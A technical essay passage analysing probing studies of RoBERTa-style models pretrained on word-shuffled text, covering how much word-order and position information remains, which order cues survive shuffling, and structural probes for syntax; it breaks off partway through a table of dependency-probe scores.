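The two models' probe results differ greatly for word order but are close for position, with R² values of 0.68 and 0.60. Ravishankar and colleagues don't compare the two probes, but a rough calculation gives the order accuracy to expect from a given R².

If a regression has a score of R², the correlation between its estimates and the true places is r = √R². Now take two words, and subtract one estimate from the other and one true place from the other. If the errors for the two words are independent, subtraction doubles the variance of the places and of the errors alike, so the correlation between the two differences is still r. The estimates put the words in the right order whenever the two differences have the same sign. For normally distributed quantities with mean zero and correlation r, the probability of this is

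1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π.

The formula gives 50 percent when R² is 0 and 100 percent when R² is 1, as it should.

| Model | Position R² | Predicted order accuracy | Measured order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 0.68 | 81% | 80–82% |
| Word-shuffled | 0.60 | 78% | 65–72% |
| No-position | 0.03 | 56% | 50–53% |

Positions in a sentence are not normally distributed, but accounting for this changes the predictions little. If positions are spread evenly and only the errors are normal, the first two predictions become 82 and 79 percent. The natural-order model's result matches its prediction almost exactly. The word-shuffled model's result is 6 to 13 points lower than predicted, so its order probe does not recover some information that its position probe does.

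The order probe's size may be part of the reason. It has 1,536 weights, 768 for each word, which is twice as many as the position probe has, and in the smallest experiment it was trained on only 2,000 pairs. A linear probe with that many weights can usually fit random labels perfectly when there are fewer than about 3,000 examples. The order probe could therefore have fitted its training pairs without error even if their labels had been random, and many different settings of the weights would have fitted equally well.

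However, the order probe for the natural-order model has just as many weights, and it reached 81.5 percent with 2,000 pairs. Probe size alone can't explain the shortfall, so the two models must also differ in how they store position. A probe needs few examples when position accounts for much of the variation along a few directions in the hidden states, but many more when the information is spread thinly over many directions and is harder to tell apart from noise. The word-shuffled model's rise to 72 percent with 10,000 pairs fits the explanation that it spreads position thinly, although its dip at 5,000 doesn't. Training the probe on 50,000 pairs would test this explanation.

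Part of the word-shuffled model's R² may also come from sentence length, which doesn't help order two words in the same sentence. The average position is 15.5 in a 30-word sentence and 5.5 in a 10-word sentence, so a probe that uses only sentence length can partly predict position. If sentence lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 30, this probe would have an R² of about 0.25 and an order accuracy of exactly 50 percent.

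Results from SentEval, a standard set of probing tasks for sentence representations, give this some support. Sinha and colleagues ran SentEval on most of their models, and on its sentence-length task the word-shuffled model scored 88 percent and the natural-order model 79 percent, so length is easier to read from the word-shuffled model. The no-position encoder is evidence against it, because its R² of 0.03 shows that an encoder doesn't automatically make length available to a linear probe. Testing the position probe on sentences of a single length would settle the question.

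### Input order and English order

The meaning of the scores depends on whether the models received shuffled or unshuffled sentences during probing. Ravishankar and colleagues describe the target as a word's position "in an unshuffled sentence", which suggests that the input was unshuffled, but they don't say so explicitly.

The models almost certainly received the probed sentences in their natural order. If the sentences had been shuffled and the probe had to recover the original places, the position embeddings would have marked the shuffled places, which don't indicate the original ones. Every model would then have had to infer the original order from the words alone. The no-position encoder always has to do this, because its hidden states are the same whatever order the words arrive in, and its R² is 0.03. The word-shuffled model never trained on an ordinary sentence, so it could hardly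 have reached 0.60 from the same information.

In that case, the probe has to predict the same position whose embedding the model added to the word at the input. Residual connections carry that embedding up through the layers, and the probe only needs to find what is left of it at the top. This takes no knowledge of English, so the probe could predict that "cat" comes first in "cat the chased dog the" as easily as it predicts that "the" comes first in "the dog chased the cat".

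Ravishankar and colleagues write that shuffled models "contain substantial information about the original word order". The "original" order in their probing experiment is the order of the test sentence, which the model received as part of its input, so the result doesn't show that the model can recover an order that shuffling destroyed. To test for that, one could put shuffled GUM sentences into the model and train one probe to predict each word's place in the shuffled input and another to predict its place in the original sentence. If the position-embedding explanation is right, the first probe should do about as well as before and the second should fall to around the no-position encoder's level.

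Wang and Chen had already shown that order can be read from position embeddings without any text, by training probes on each model's table of 512 embeddings. The order probe got 7 percent of pairs wrong with RoBERTa's table and 20 percent with BERT's. Most of these pairs were much farther apart than two words in a sentence can be, which makes them easier to order. The position error was 6 places for RoBERTa and 34 for BERT. An error of 6 is small among 512 places but large in a 30-word sentence, so these tables distinguish distant places better than near ones.

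The held-out vocabulary in the position probe rules out memorising where particular words tend to occur, but it does not rule out reading position embeddings. The embedding for place 7 is the same whatever word stands there, so a probe that reads position embeddings should work on new words too.

The table lacks a natural baseline, an untrained RoBERTa with position embeddings. For that network's input, the formula above converts the earlier estimated R² of about 0.96 into an order accuracy of 94 percent. Twelve layers of random weights would blur the signal by an amount that would have to be measured. The untrained network might well still score higher than both trained models on these probes, which would mean that training made position harder to read, on both natural and shuffled text. Sinha and colleagues already had a randomly initialised RoBERTa among their baselines, so the comparison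 would have taken little extra work.

Ravishankar and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Lin, Tan and Frank, which found that BERT encodes word order in its lower layers but not in its higher ones. The final-layer scores may therefore understate how much position information the trained models contain in earlier layers. They may also exaggerate the difference between natural and shuffled training, if position information is merely lost at an earlier layer in one model than in the other.

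### What the position embeddings learned from shuffled text

Ravishankar and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the probe could do as well on an untrained network. They test the probe on places held out from its training. In an untrained network, the embedding for place 7 is a random vector unrelated to those for places 6 and 8, so a probe that has never seen a word at place 7 has no basis for putting that word between its neighbours. If the probe still orders words at place 7 correctly, the embeddings must form some kind of sequence, which must come from training because random initialisation doesn't produce one.

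The reasoning is sound, but the experiment is a weak test of it because the paper doesn't specify how the test pairs used the held-out positions. If one word of a pair was in a held-out position and the other in a familiar one, the probe could rely on the word in the familiar position alone. That strategy is correct about 76 percent of the time, more often than the word-shuffled model was. If both words were in held-out positions, each run tested only one pair of positions, and an average over three runs would depend heavily on which positions were chosen.

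The position embeddings provide better evidence. Ravishankar and colleagues computed the correlation between every two position embeddings in each model. Two random vectors of 768 numbers have a correlation within a few hundredths of zero. In the models trained on shuffled sentences, the embeddings of neighbouring positions are clearly correlated. Within a small window, the correlation falls as the positions get farther apart, in much the same way throughout the sequence. An untrained network does not have this pattern.

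To find out whether the pattern comes from the text, they trained much smaller RoBERTa models, with one attention head and vectors a twelfth of the usual size, on 100,000 sentences from the Toronto Books Corpus. A pattern appeared in the position embeddings when words were shuffled within each sentence, but not when they were shuffled across the whole corpus with sentence lengths kept. The models had the same architecture, so the difference must come from clues that survive when words move only within their own sentence. The main clue seems to be that the pieces of a split word stay together and in order.

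The correlations between position embeddings are good evidence that the model learned which places are near each other, but not that it learned which of two words English normally puts first. The correlation between places 3 and 4 is the same as between places 4 and 3. Reversing the whole table, so that the last embedding became the first, would not change a pattern that depends only on distance.

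### Tests that depend on normal English order

Some probing tasks can't be solved from position embeddings, because they test whether a word is in the right place, not just which place it is in. Two of these, BigramShift and CoordinationInversion, are in SentEval. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) describes BigramShift as a mix of intact sentences and sentences in which two random neighbouring words are swapped. The probe has to distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the chased dog the cat". CoordinationInversion uses sentences made of two joined clauses and swaps the clauses in half of them, so that "he fell and she laughed" becomes "she laughed and he fell". Chance accuracy is 50 percent on both tasks.

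Sinha and colleagues trained these probes on the final layer of their frozen models, with three copies of each.

| Model | BigramShift | CoordinationInversion |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 81.82 | 70.87 |
| Runs of four words kept | 76.12 | 61.31 |
| Runs of three words kept | 77.36 | 60.00 |
| Runs of two words kept | 75.44 | 59.46 |
| Word-shuffled | 58.37 | 56.98 |
| Corpus-resampled | 57.42 | 56.26 |

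The word-shuffled model scores less than one point above the corpus-resampled model on each task. The corpus-resampled model trained on random strings of words, which contain no information about normal English order, so its score is a reasonable estimate of what the probe can score by itself. The probe can learn a few regularities of English order from its thousands of labelled training sentences. On BigramShift, the natural-order model scores 24.4 points above this baseline and the word-shuffled model 0.95 points above it, or about 4 percent as much. On CoordinationInversion, the word-shuffled model's gain is about 5 percent of the natural-order model's.

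On the order probe, by contrast, the word-shuffled model keeps much of the natural-order model's advantage over chance. With 10,000 pairs, it scores 22 points above chance, compared with 30 for the natural-order model. If the word-shuffled model had reconstructed normal English order from scrambled text, it should have kept much of the advantage on BigramShift too. The position-embedding explanation correctly predicts a decent score for recovering the input order and a score close to chance for detecting whether that order is normal.

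These probes are not always linear, because SentEval's procedure tries a hidden layer of 0, 50, 100 or 200 units and keeps whichever works best on a validation set. This would make a high score harder to interpret, since the probe might have learned part of the task itself, but it makes the word-shuffled model's low scores more convincing, because even a more flexible probe recovered hardly anything. The comparison is incomplete because Sinha and colleagues didn't report SentEval scores for the no-position encoder, and Ravishankar and colleagues didn't report order and position probes for the corpus-resampled model. The latter would be especially useful, since the corpus-resampled model has position embeddings but trained on text with no real word order.

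Models need only a little ordinary word order in their training text to do much better on BigramShift. Keeping pairs of words together raises the score from 58 to 75 percent, and keeping longer runs together adds at most two more points. A model that has seen "the dog" often and "dog the" rarely can detect most swaps of neighbouring words without knowing how a whole sentence fits together. CoordinationInversion depends on order over a longer stretch, and short runs help much less with it. Even the model trained on runs of four reaches only 61 percent, compared with 57 for the word-shuffled model and 71 for the natural-order model.

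Results for the word-shuffled model vary widely among probes for syntax trees, which also depend partly on normal order. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) recovered 9 percent of the links between words with a structural probe, compared with 82 percent for BERT. Sinha and colleagues recovered 56 to 57 percent from the word-shuffled model with linear parsing probes.

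Sinha and colleagues also considered whether a transformer might work out the correct word order from unordered text. They argue that it could at best learn the most likely order of a set of words. From "man", "dog" and "bites", it might infer "dog bites man", which would be wrong whenever the sentence was "man bites dog". Their pseudo-perplexity results suggest that the word-shuffled model hadn't learned even the most likely order. It predicted hidden words worse in ordinary sentences than in shuffled ones, with a score above 200 compared with 104. A model that had learned normal word order would do better on ordinary sentences.

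## How order cues survive in shuffled text

If a shuffle made every order of a block of tokens equally likely, position embeddings would have nothing to learn, because the best guess for a hidden token would depend only on which other tokens are in the block. But the word-shuffled model's embeddings of neighbouring positions are correlated, so its training text must have kept some trace of order or distance. Ravishankar and colleagues point to three cues: the pieces of split words, words that stay neighbours by chance, and a link between a sentence's length and its words. The evidence for the first is good, but the second is weaker than they suggest, and the third gives little information about which word comes first.

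### Pieces of split words

Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into subword tokens, so the tokens within each word stayed together and in order. "The unshuffled deck won" has four words but six tokens, because "unshuffled" becomes "un", "shuff" and "led".

| Procedure | Resulting tokens |
|---|---|
| No shuffling | the · un · shuff · led · deck · won |
| Shuffle the words, then split | un · shuff · led · won · the · deck |
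| Split, then shuffle the tokens | led · deck · un · won · the · shuff |

A word's three pieces stay together and in order if the words are shuffled before being split into tokens, but only by chance if the split comes first and the tokens are shuffled. In a six-token sentence, treating the three pieces as one block leaves four items to arrange, so 4! = 24 of the 6! = 720 possible orders keep the word intact, a chance of 1 in 30. In a 25-token sentence, the chance is 1 in 600.

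Training rewards a model for learning this. Suppose "shuff" is hidden. The model can predict it confidently if it can detect that "un" is just before the gap and "led" just after it, but not if it can detect only that both are somewhere in the sentence, since they might belong to different words. Because "unshuffled" can appear anywhere, the model needs a way of finding adjacent tokens that works as well at position 20 as at position 3, which requires the embeddings of neighbouring positions to be related in a consistent way.

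The cue also indicates direction, because "un" always comes before "shuff" within a word. But it only covers tokens in the same word, so a model can't learn from it that "the" usually comes before "dog".

The full-size corpus-resampled model also had this cue, because its training text kept the order inside each word and name. It is still a fair baseline for knowledge of sentence structure.

### Neighbours that survive by accident

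A uniform shuffle of n words can leave some original neighbours together. Treating "the dog" as one item leaves n − 1 items, which can be arranged in (n − 1)! of the n! possible orders, so the pair stays intact with probability 1/n. This is 20 percent in a 5-word sentence and 4 percent in a 25-word one. A sentence has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, so on average slightly less than one survives, whatever the length.

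Ravishankar and colleagues argue that short sentences therefore strengthen the association between words that were neighbours in the original text, but this doesn't follow if the shuffle is uniform. The gluing argument applies to any two words in the sentence, in either order, so "dog the" also appears with probability 1/n, as does "the" followed by a word from the far end of the sentence. Original neighbours end up adjacent no more often than other pairs, so the model can't learn which pairs were neighbours.

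However, the shuffle that Sinha and colleagues used wasn't uniform, because no word could keep its place. That rule favours surviving pairs. If "the dog" moves as a unit, either both words are in their old places or neither is, so there is only one way to break the rule. The reversed pair "dog the" has two ways to break it, since either word could land in its old place while the other doesn't. Counting the permitted orders gives these probabilities, averaged over the neighbouring pairs in a sentence:

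| Words in sentence | Uniform shuffle, either order | With the rule, original order | With the rule, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| 25 | 4% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

In a three-word sentence, each of the two permitted orders keeps one pair of adjacent words from the original. A two-word sentence is always reversed, so "thank you" becomes "you thank". The order cue in these short sentences is real, but it comes from the shuffling rule and has almost vanished in 25-word sentences.

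The fixed random seed also makes the survival of order cues less accidental, because shuffling keeps the same pairs of positions together in nearly all sentences of the same length. The comparison with varied seeds covered only language tasks, not position embeddings.

Ravishankar and colleagues also plotted how many neighbouring token pairs survive shuffling in 50,000 sentences. They found substantial overlap with the original pairs, especially when words were shuffled before being split into tokens. Most of the difference between shuffling before and after the split probably comes from words with several tokens, which a word shuffle keeps intact. For example, a sentence of 20 words and 25 tokens has 5 neighbouring token pairs inside words and 19 between words. A uniform word shuffle keeps all 5 pairs inside words and an average of 0.95 between words, which together make up about 25 percent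 of the 24 pairs. A uniform token shuffle keeps an average of 4 percent.

Sinha and colleagues compared a million sentences with their shuffled versions using BLEU-2, a machine translation score, and got 0.493. Standard BLEU-2 is the geometric mean of the overlap in single words and the overlap in adjacent word pairs. Shuffling keeps every word, so the single-word overlap is perfect, and the pair overlap would then be about 0.493², or 24 percent. That matches the expected overlap for five-word sentences but is far too high for sentences of ordinary length. Repeated words may have raised the score, and so may the smoothing that BLEU programs often apply to short texts.

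### What sentence boundaries give away

Position 20 exists only in sentences with at least 20 tokens. Tokens that are more common in long sentences are therefore more common at position 20 than at position 1, even after a perfect shuffle within each sentence. Suppose half of all sentences have 5 tokens and half have 25, and "okay" makes up 10 percent of the tokens in the short sentences but never appears in the long ones. After shuffling, "okay" makes up 5 percent of the tokens at each of the first five positions and never appears at later ones. A model can therefore use the embedding for position 20 to rule out "okay". The same adjustment applies at every position from 6 to 25, which favors similar embeddings for those positions during training.

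Cirrincione's theory fits this case, although it isn't about shuffled text. Across a corpus, each position has its own distribution of words. He conjectures that if these distributions grow less alike with distance, the trained embeddings do too, and he proves this for a simplified setting in which the attention weights barely change. In text shuffled uniformly within sentences, the distributions differ only because of sentence length. If tokens are redrawn from the whole corpus, every position has the same distribution, so there are no differences between positions to learn.

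In ordinary models, word distributions seem to explain only a little about position embeddings. Cirrincione compared the distances between BERT's position embeddings with the differences between word distributions in a collection of film-review sentences and found a correlation of 0.17.

From the length cue, a model can learn roughly how long a sentence must be to contain a given position. The cue doesn't help it order two words in the same sentence, since shuffling could put either one anywhere. The cue also depends on each training example holding one sentence. RoBERTa typically trains on windows of up to 512 tokens, which can hold many sentences, so position 200 can fall anywhere within a sentence.

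Such windows create a different cue, because shuffling within sentences keeps each sentence's words close together. If every sentence has 25 tokens and the boundaries fall at random, two tokens m places apart belong to the same sentence with probability 1 − m/25. That is 96 percent for neighbours, 60 percent for tokens ten places apart and zero for tokens 25 or more places apart. Words from the same sentence help to predict one another, so attending to nearby tokens improves a model's predictions even if their order is random. This could produce correlations that fall with distance in a full-size model, even without the cue from split words.

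Sinha and colleagues trained a model on text with words shuffled across whole 512-token windows, which scatters each sentence but keeps the pieces of each split word together and in order. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 77.6 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 82.6 for the word-shuffled model and 63.4 for the no-position encoder. On PAWS, which tests whether sentences with much the same words are paraphrases, the three models scored 77.3, 89.7 and 57.2, though the first model's score varied widely between runs.

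Keeping sentences together evidently helps. The split words may explain why the window-shuffled model still beats the no-position encoder. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning used ordinary sentences, and only a model with position embeddings could learn from their word order.

### Reading the correlation plots

Ravishankar and colleagues display the correlations between position embeddings as a grid, where row i, column j shows the correlation between positions i and j. The main diagonal is all 1s because it compares each embedding with itself. In a model that has learned about distance, the correlation falls with distance from the diagonal and is constant along any line parallel to it, since every cell on such a line compares positions the same distance apart, such as 3 and 4 or 20 and 21.

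*On Position Embeddings in BERT* (Wang, Shang et al., 2021) formally defines these properties as monotonicity and translation invariance. Sinusoidal embeddings are exactly translation invariant, because the dot product of the embeddings for places x and y is a sum of terms cos(ω(x − y)), one for each frequency ω, and so depends only on x − y. They are monotonic only up to a distance of about 50 places, after which the sum no longer falls steadily.

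Learned position embeddings are less regular. In a similar grid for BERT, Wang and Chen found that nearby positions were alike, but there was no clear pattern at longer distances. The grid also had a break at position 128, the maximum sequence length in the first stage of BERT's training. RoBERTa's grid was much the same, with slightly more structure among nearby positions, while GPT-2's had a regular pattern throughout. Wang and Chen suggest that encoders depend less on exact positions because they can usually fill a gap using the nearest words on both sides.

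Wang and colleagues then fed BERT the same word repeatedly, so that only position could affect its attention. On their monotonicity index, where 0 is perfect, ordinary BERT scored 0.02 for distances up to 20 places and 0.25 for all distances. BERT without position embeddings scored 0.14 and 0.54. Ordinary BERT's attention therefore falls quite reliably with distance, but mainly over short distances.

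These patterns come from training. Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2023), in *The Locality and Symmetry of Positional Encodings*, found that attention became more concentrated around each token during training in all three models they tested. They suggest that this helps a model combine neighbouring units, starting with the pieces of split words. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the share of variation in a grid of dot products that depends on distance alone increased with longer training in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT.

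Cirrincione counted how often the nearer of two positions has the more distant embedding. This happened in 25 percent of comparisons for pretrained BERT and 48 percent for a copy trained briefly from scratch. Random embeddings give about 50 percent.

The grid for the full-size word-shuffled model also has both properties within a small window, but Ravishankar and colleagues judged this by eye. Sinha and colleagues released their models, so anyone could apply these measures to those models.

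### Removing the cues in small models

To separate the cues, Ravishankar and colleagues trained the small models described earlier on different versions of the training text. Each model had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and trained for 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

| Training text | Cues it can contain | Correlations between position embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled within sentences, then split | Split words, surviving neighbours, length | Change sign with distance, with bands of varying strength |
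| Text split, then tokens shuffled within sentences | Surviving neighbours, length | Change sign with distance, no bands |
| Tokens shuffled across the corpus, sentence lengths kept | None of the three | No pattern |
| Tokens drawn from separate vocabularies for short and long sentences | Length | A pattern returns |

The first two rows give the best evidence for the split-word cue. The bands disappear when words are split before the text is shuffled. The full-size models have similar bands. Ravishankar and colleagues think the bands reflect attention to tokens at fixed distances.

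For the last row, they split the vocabulary into halves of 2,500 tokens with about the same total frequency. They chose a sentence-length cutoff that put half the corpus's tokens in shorter sentences and half in longer ones. Short sentences drew 80 percent of their tokens from the first half of the vocabulary and 20 percent from the second, and long sentences did the reverse. A token from the first half was therefore four times as common in short sentences as in long ones.

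The experiment shows that a length cue can shape position embeddings, but few real words differ this much between short and long sentences. The second row is more informative about natural text. A uniform shuffle makes surviving neighbours useless, so length is the most likely cause of the pattern in that row, provided the small models' shuffle didn't also prevent tokens from keeping their places.

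Position embeddings can have a pattern that the rest of the network doesn't use, so Ravishankar and colleagues also looked at attention. For each token in 100 sentences, they found the token it attended to most in every head and layer, and recorded how many places apart the two were. They then plotted how common each distance was.

Even random attention produces a peak at short distances in such a plot, because a 20-token sentence has 19 pairs of tokens one place apart but only one pair 19 places apart. A better baseline is the no-position encoder, whose attention was spread more evenly. In the full-size word-shuffled model, attention tended to be strongest between adjacent tokens from the first layer on. The small models showed a similar contrast in their early layers between shuffling before and after words were split. This links the split-word cue to what the network computes. But the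 method records only the largest attention weight, so a token with 10 percent of its attention on its neighbour and 9 percent on every other token counts the same as one with 90 percent on its neighbour.

Ravishankar and colleagues describe the small models as proofs of concept, and there are good reasons to treat them as no more than that. The models trained on only 100,000 sentences. Their vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, compared with RoBERTa's usual 50,000 or so, splits many more words and exaggerates the split-word cue. Their plots are also noisier because their embeddings have only 64 numbers. Two random vectors of that size typically have a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative, compared with 0.04 for vectors of 768 numbers. Finally, the results are visual patterns without a numerical score.

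The biggest gap is that the order and position probes were run only on the full-size models, so the experiments don't show how much of the word-shuffled model's 65 to 72 percent order accuracy depends on any of these cues. Much of that accuracy may not depend on them at all, since a probe can recover position from random embeddings.

### What a clean scrambled corpus needs

A corpus with none of these cues would have to meet four conditions:

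- The split into tokens comes before the shuffle.
- Each block gets a fresh random order, so that a model can't learn a fixed rearrangement.
- Every order is equally likely, including those that leave some tokens in place.
- The blocks all have the same length and fill the model's whole input, so that neither sentence length nor sentence membership depends on place.

The window-shuffled corpus that Sinha and colleagues built comes close to the last condition but fails the first, because they shuffled words.

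Research on "impossible languages", which tests whether models can learn languages that no human could, has produced better shuffles. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of BabyLM, a modest-sized corpus. In one version, they shuffled the tokens within each sentence independently at random. They describe the result as pure bags of words, which is accurate for the order within a sentence. But each sentence keeps its length and its tokens, so the boundary cues remain.

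In other versions, Kallini and colleagues used one fixed order for all sentences with the same number of tokens. GPT-2 predicted this text better than the randomly shuffled text, and each model did better on its own fixed order than on the others. It was therefore reasonable to worry about the fixed seed that Sinha and colleagues used. But Kallini and colleagues point out that a model can benefit from a fixed order without undoing the shuffle. If a few sentence lengths are very common, similar words keep landing in the same places and become easier to predict.

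Later studies haven't improved on this shuffle. The first experiment in *Anything Goes?* (2025), a comparison across several languages, reuses the fixed orders and adds two new ones, all reversible. In *Word Order and World Knowledge*, Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) used word analogies to test the shuffled models that Sinha and colleagues had released. They also trained new models on text in which the subject, verb and object always come in the same order, which is a different kind of change from shuffling.

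The random shuffle by Kallini and colleagues comes closest to a corpus without order cues, but they used it to train GPT-2, a decoder whose causal mask supplies position information regardless of the text. The missing experiment is to train an encoder with position embeddings on tokens shuffled uniformly within blocks of fixed length. An order probe on that model would measure how much position information remains after training on text without order cues.

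## Probes for the distance between words

An order probe predicts which of two words comes first, but not how far apart they are. Research on distance has mostly dealt with tree distance, the number of links between two words in a syntax tree, and only occasionally with linear distance. The two are closely related, because about half of the links in an English syntax tree join neighbouring words. A probe for tree distance can therefore score fairly well just by detecting which words are adjacent. The word-shuffled model's hidden states contain position information, so a tree-distance probe trained on them should do at least moderately well, but published results range from fairly good to no better than chance.

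### How a structural probe recovers a tree

In the syntax trees that Hewitt and Manning used, every word except one is linked to the word it depends on, called its head. In "dogs chase black cats", both "dogs" and "cats" depend on "chase", and "black" depends on "cats". "Chase" and "black" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart in the tree, while "chase" and "cats" are two places apart in the sentence but directly linked.

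A structural probe estimates the tree distance between words i and j as ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖², and training adjusts the matrix B to minimise

Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i,j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |,

where d_T(i,j) is the true tree distance and n_s is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by n_s² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the sum.

Suppose a probe produces the estimates in the last column for the example sentence.

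| Pair | Linear distance | Tree distance | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| dogs, black | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| dogs, cats | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| chase, black | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| chase, cats | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| black, cats | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The six errors add up to 2.3. The formula counts each pair in both directions and divides by 4², so this sentence contributes 4.6/16, or about 0.29, to the loss.

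The next step turns the estimates into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. A simple procedure goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and links each pair unless the link would close a loop. Here it links "black" with "cats" (0.7), "dogs" with "chase" (1.2) and "chase" with "cats" (1.4), which connects every word. All three links are correct, so the UUAS, the share of true links that the probe recovers, is 100 percent. If the estimate for "chase" and "black" had been 1.3 rather than 1.5, the procedure would have linked those adjacent words instead of "chase" and "cats", and the UUAS would have been 67 percent.

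The tree depends only on the ranking of the estimated distances, so a probe that recovers each word's exact position along a single direction links every word to its neighbours, even though it estimates longer distances poorly.

### What nearness alone recovers

Hewitt and Manning used such a chain of neighbours as a baseline. In "dogs chase black cats", it gets two of the three links right. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with annotated syntax, it scores 48.9 percent, the share of links that join neighbours. They write that a model that encodes word positions "should be able to meet this baseline". They compared the baseline with probes on several kinds of vectors, including some from ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks.

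| Source of the tree | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours, no probe | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors, averaged over the sentence with more weight on nearby words | 51.7 |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained recurrent network | 59.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

A probe recovers about a quarter of the links from word vectors without context, even though these vectors contain no position information. It can learn, for example, to place words like "the" close to nouns. Adding an untrained network on top of those vectors raises the score to 59.8 percent, so only about 20 points of BERT-base's score depend on more than word identity and an untrained network.

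Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, ran a similar test on an encoder. They replaced the attention layers of multilingual BERT with random ones but kept its trained word vectors and position embeddings. On English web text, the probe scored 57.4 percent with the random layers and 80.1 percent with the trained ones, while the chain scored 41.5 percent. But in four of the eleven languages they tested (Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese), the randomised model scored below the chain, though its lowest score among these was still 41 percent. Position embeddings at the input therefore don't guarantee that a structural probe will match the chain.

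*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) compares its results for syntax trees with those for the chain, a tree that links each word only to its neighbours, to confirm that the probe picks up some syntax as well as word order.

A structural probe can also learn linear distance directly. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) trained probes on each of BERT-large's 24 layers to predict how many places apart two words are. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates rank all the pairs correctly. The correlation reached 0.98 at layer 4 and fell markedly towards the last layers. For tree distance, the best score was 0.84, at around layer 17. Position is therefore easiest to read near the input, where BERT adds its position embeddings, and syntax much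 later.

As a control, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the same kind of probe on randomly generated trees and got a rank correlation of only about 0.22, even on the training sentences. So the probe's success with linear distance isn't due to memorisation. When they added a penalty that pushed the linear-distance probe to use fewer dimensions, 11 were enough for a correlation of 0.97, compared with the 29 that an exact fit needs for a 30-word sentence.

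### How linear distance affects probe scores

Structural probes are much better at recovering links between nearby words than between distant ones. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, studied this with probes on BERT-large and two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained the probes on ordinary web text and tested them on artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

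Putting adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", changes only the distance between them. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. Adding a noun near the verb causes a different error. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", although only "keys" is the subject.

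Sentences with clauses inside clauses show that the distance between words can affect a probe's accuracy more than their depth in the syntax tree. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are deepest in the tree but adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are at the top but far apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe recovered the inner links more accurately than the outer ones.

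This bias could come from the probe, because most of the links it trains on are short. It could also come from the language model, which may represent long links poorly or in a form no linear map can read. Diego-Simón and colleagues raise all three possibilities, but their experiments don't distinguish between them. The probes must detect more than nearness, though, because they did far better than a baseline that built trees from linear distance plus random noise.

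Vigneaux and colleagues looked at how the effect differs among 42 types of syntactic relation, such as the link between a noun and its adjective. For each type, they calculated the share of links that the probe recovered at each linear distance δ. On average, this share falls steeply over the first few words and then levels off, which roughly fits

share recovered = a + b ln δ.

When b is negative, each doubling of the distance lowers the share by the same amount. The curve was fitted separately for each relation and layer, with a median R² of 0.777 for BERT-base and medians between 0.588 and 0.752 for four other models.

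They then ran a regression across the 42 relations to predict how much of each one a probe recovers. The predictors were the average of ln δ, its spread, and the diversity of the words that serve as heads. For BERT-base, these explained 73.6 percent of the variance, and the coefficient on average ln δ was −0.252. If one relation's links are typically twice as long as another's and the other two predictors are equal, the regression predicts that the probe recovers 17 percentage points less of the longer one (0.252 × ln 2 ≈ 0.17).

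| Model | Where position enters | Peak UUAS | Regression R² | Coefficient on mean log distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Token vectors | 81.5 | 0.736 | −0.252 |
| GPT-2 | Token vectors | 77.6 | 0.744 | −0.218 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Attention | 78.8 | 0.609 | −0.226 |
| ModernBERT-base | Attention | 76.2 | 0.700 | −0.216 |
| GPT-J-6B | Attention | 78.3 | 0.746 | −0.193 |

The coefficients are similar for encoders and decoders. They are also similar whether a model adds position embeddings to its token vectors or brings in position only through attention. So the distance effect doesn't arise simply because the probe picks up position embeddings.

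The regression compares different relations, however, and those with long links differ from those with short links in other ways too. A relation that joins two clauses is usually long, but it may also be harder to identify at any length. When each relation is examined separately, the effect of distance varies. Links between a verb and its auxiliary follow the logarithmic curve almost perfectly. Links between a verb and a clause that is its object, as in "I think he needs cookies", cover the widest range of distances, but the probe recovers long ones about as often as short ones, so distance alone doesn't make a link hard to recover.

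### Dependency probes on models trained on shuffled text

Sinha and colleagues used a probe that works more like a parser on their shuffled models. It applies one learned map to each possible head and another to each possible dependent, then combines the results into a score for every pair of words. It converts each word's scores into probabilities and picks the most probable head. In the linear version, both maps are linear, although the score multiplies their outputs. The measure is the unlabelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which the probe picks the right head. It is stricter than UUAS because it requires the right direction as well as the right pair.

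These are averages over three copies of each model, on the Penn Treebank and the English Web Treebank, a collection of annotated web text.

| Model | Penn, linear | Penn, nonlinear | Web, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 66.47 | 86.99 | 66.26 |
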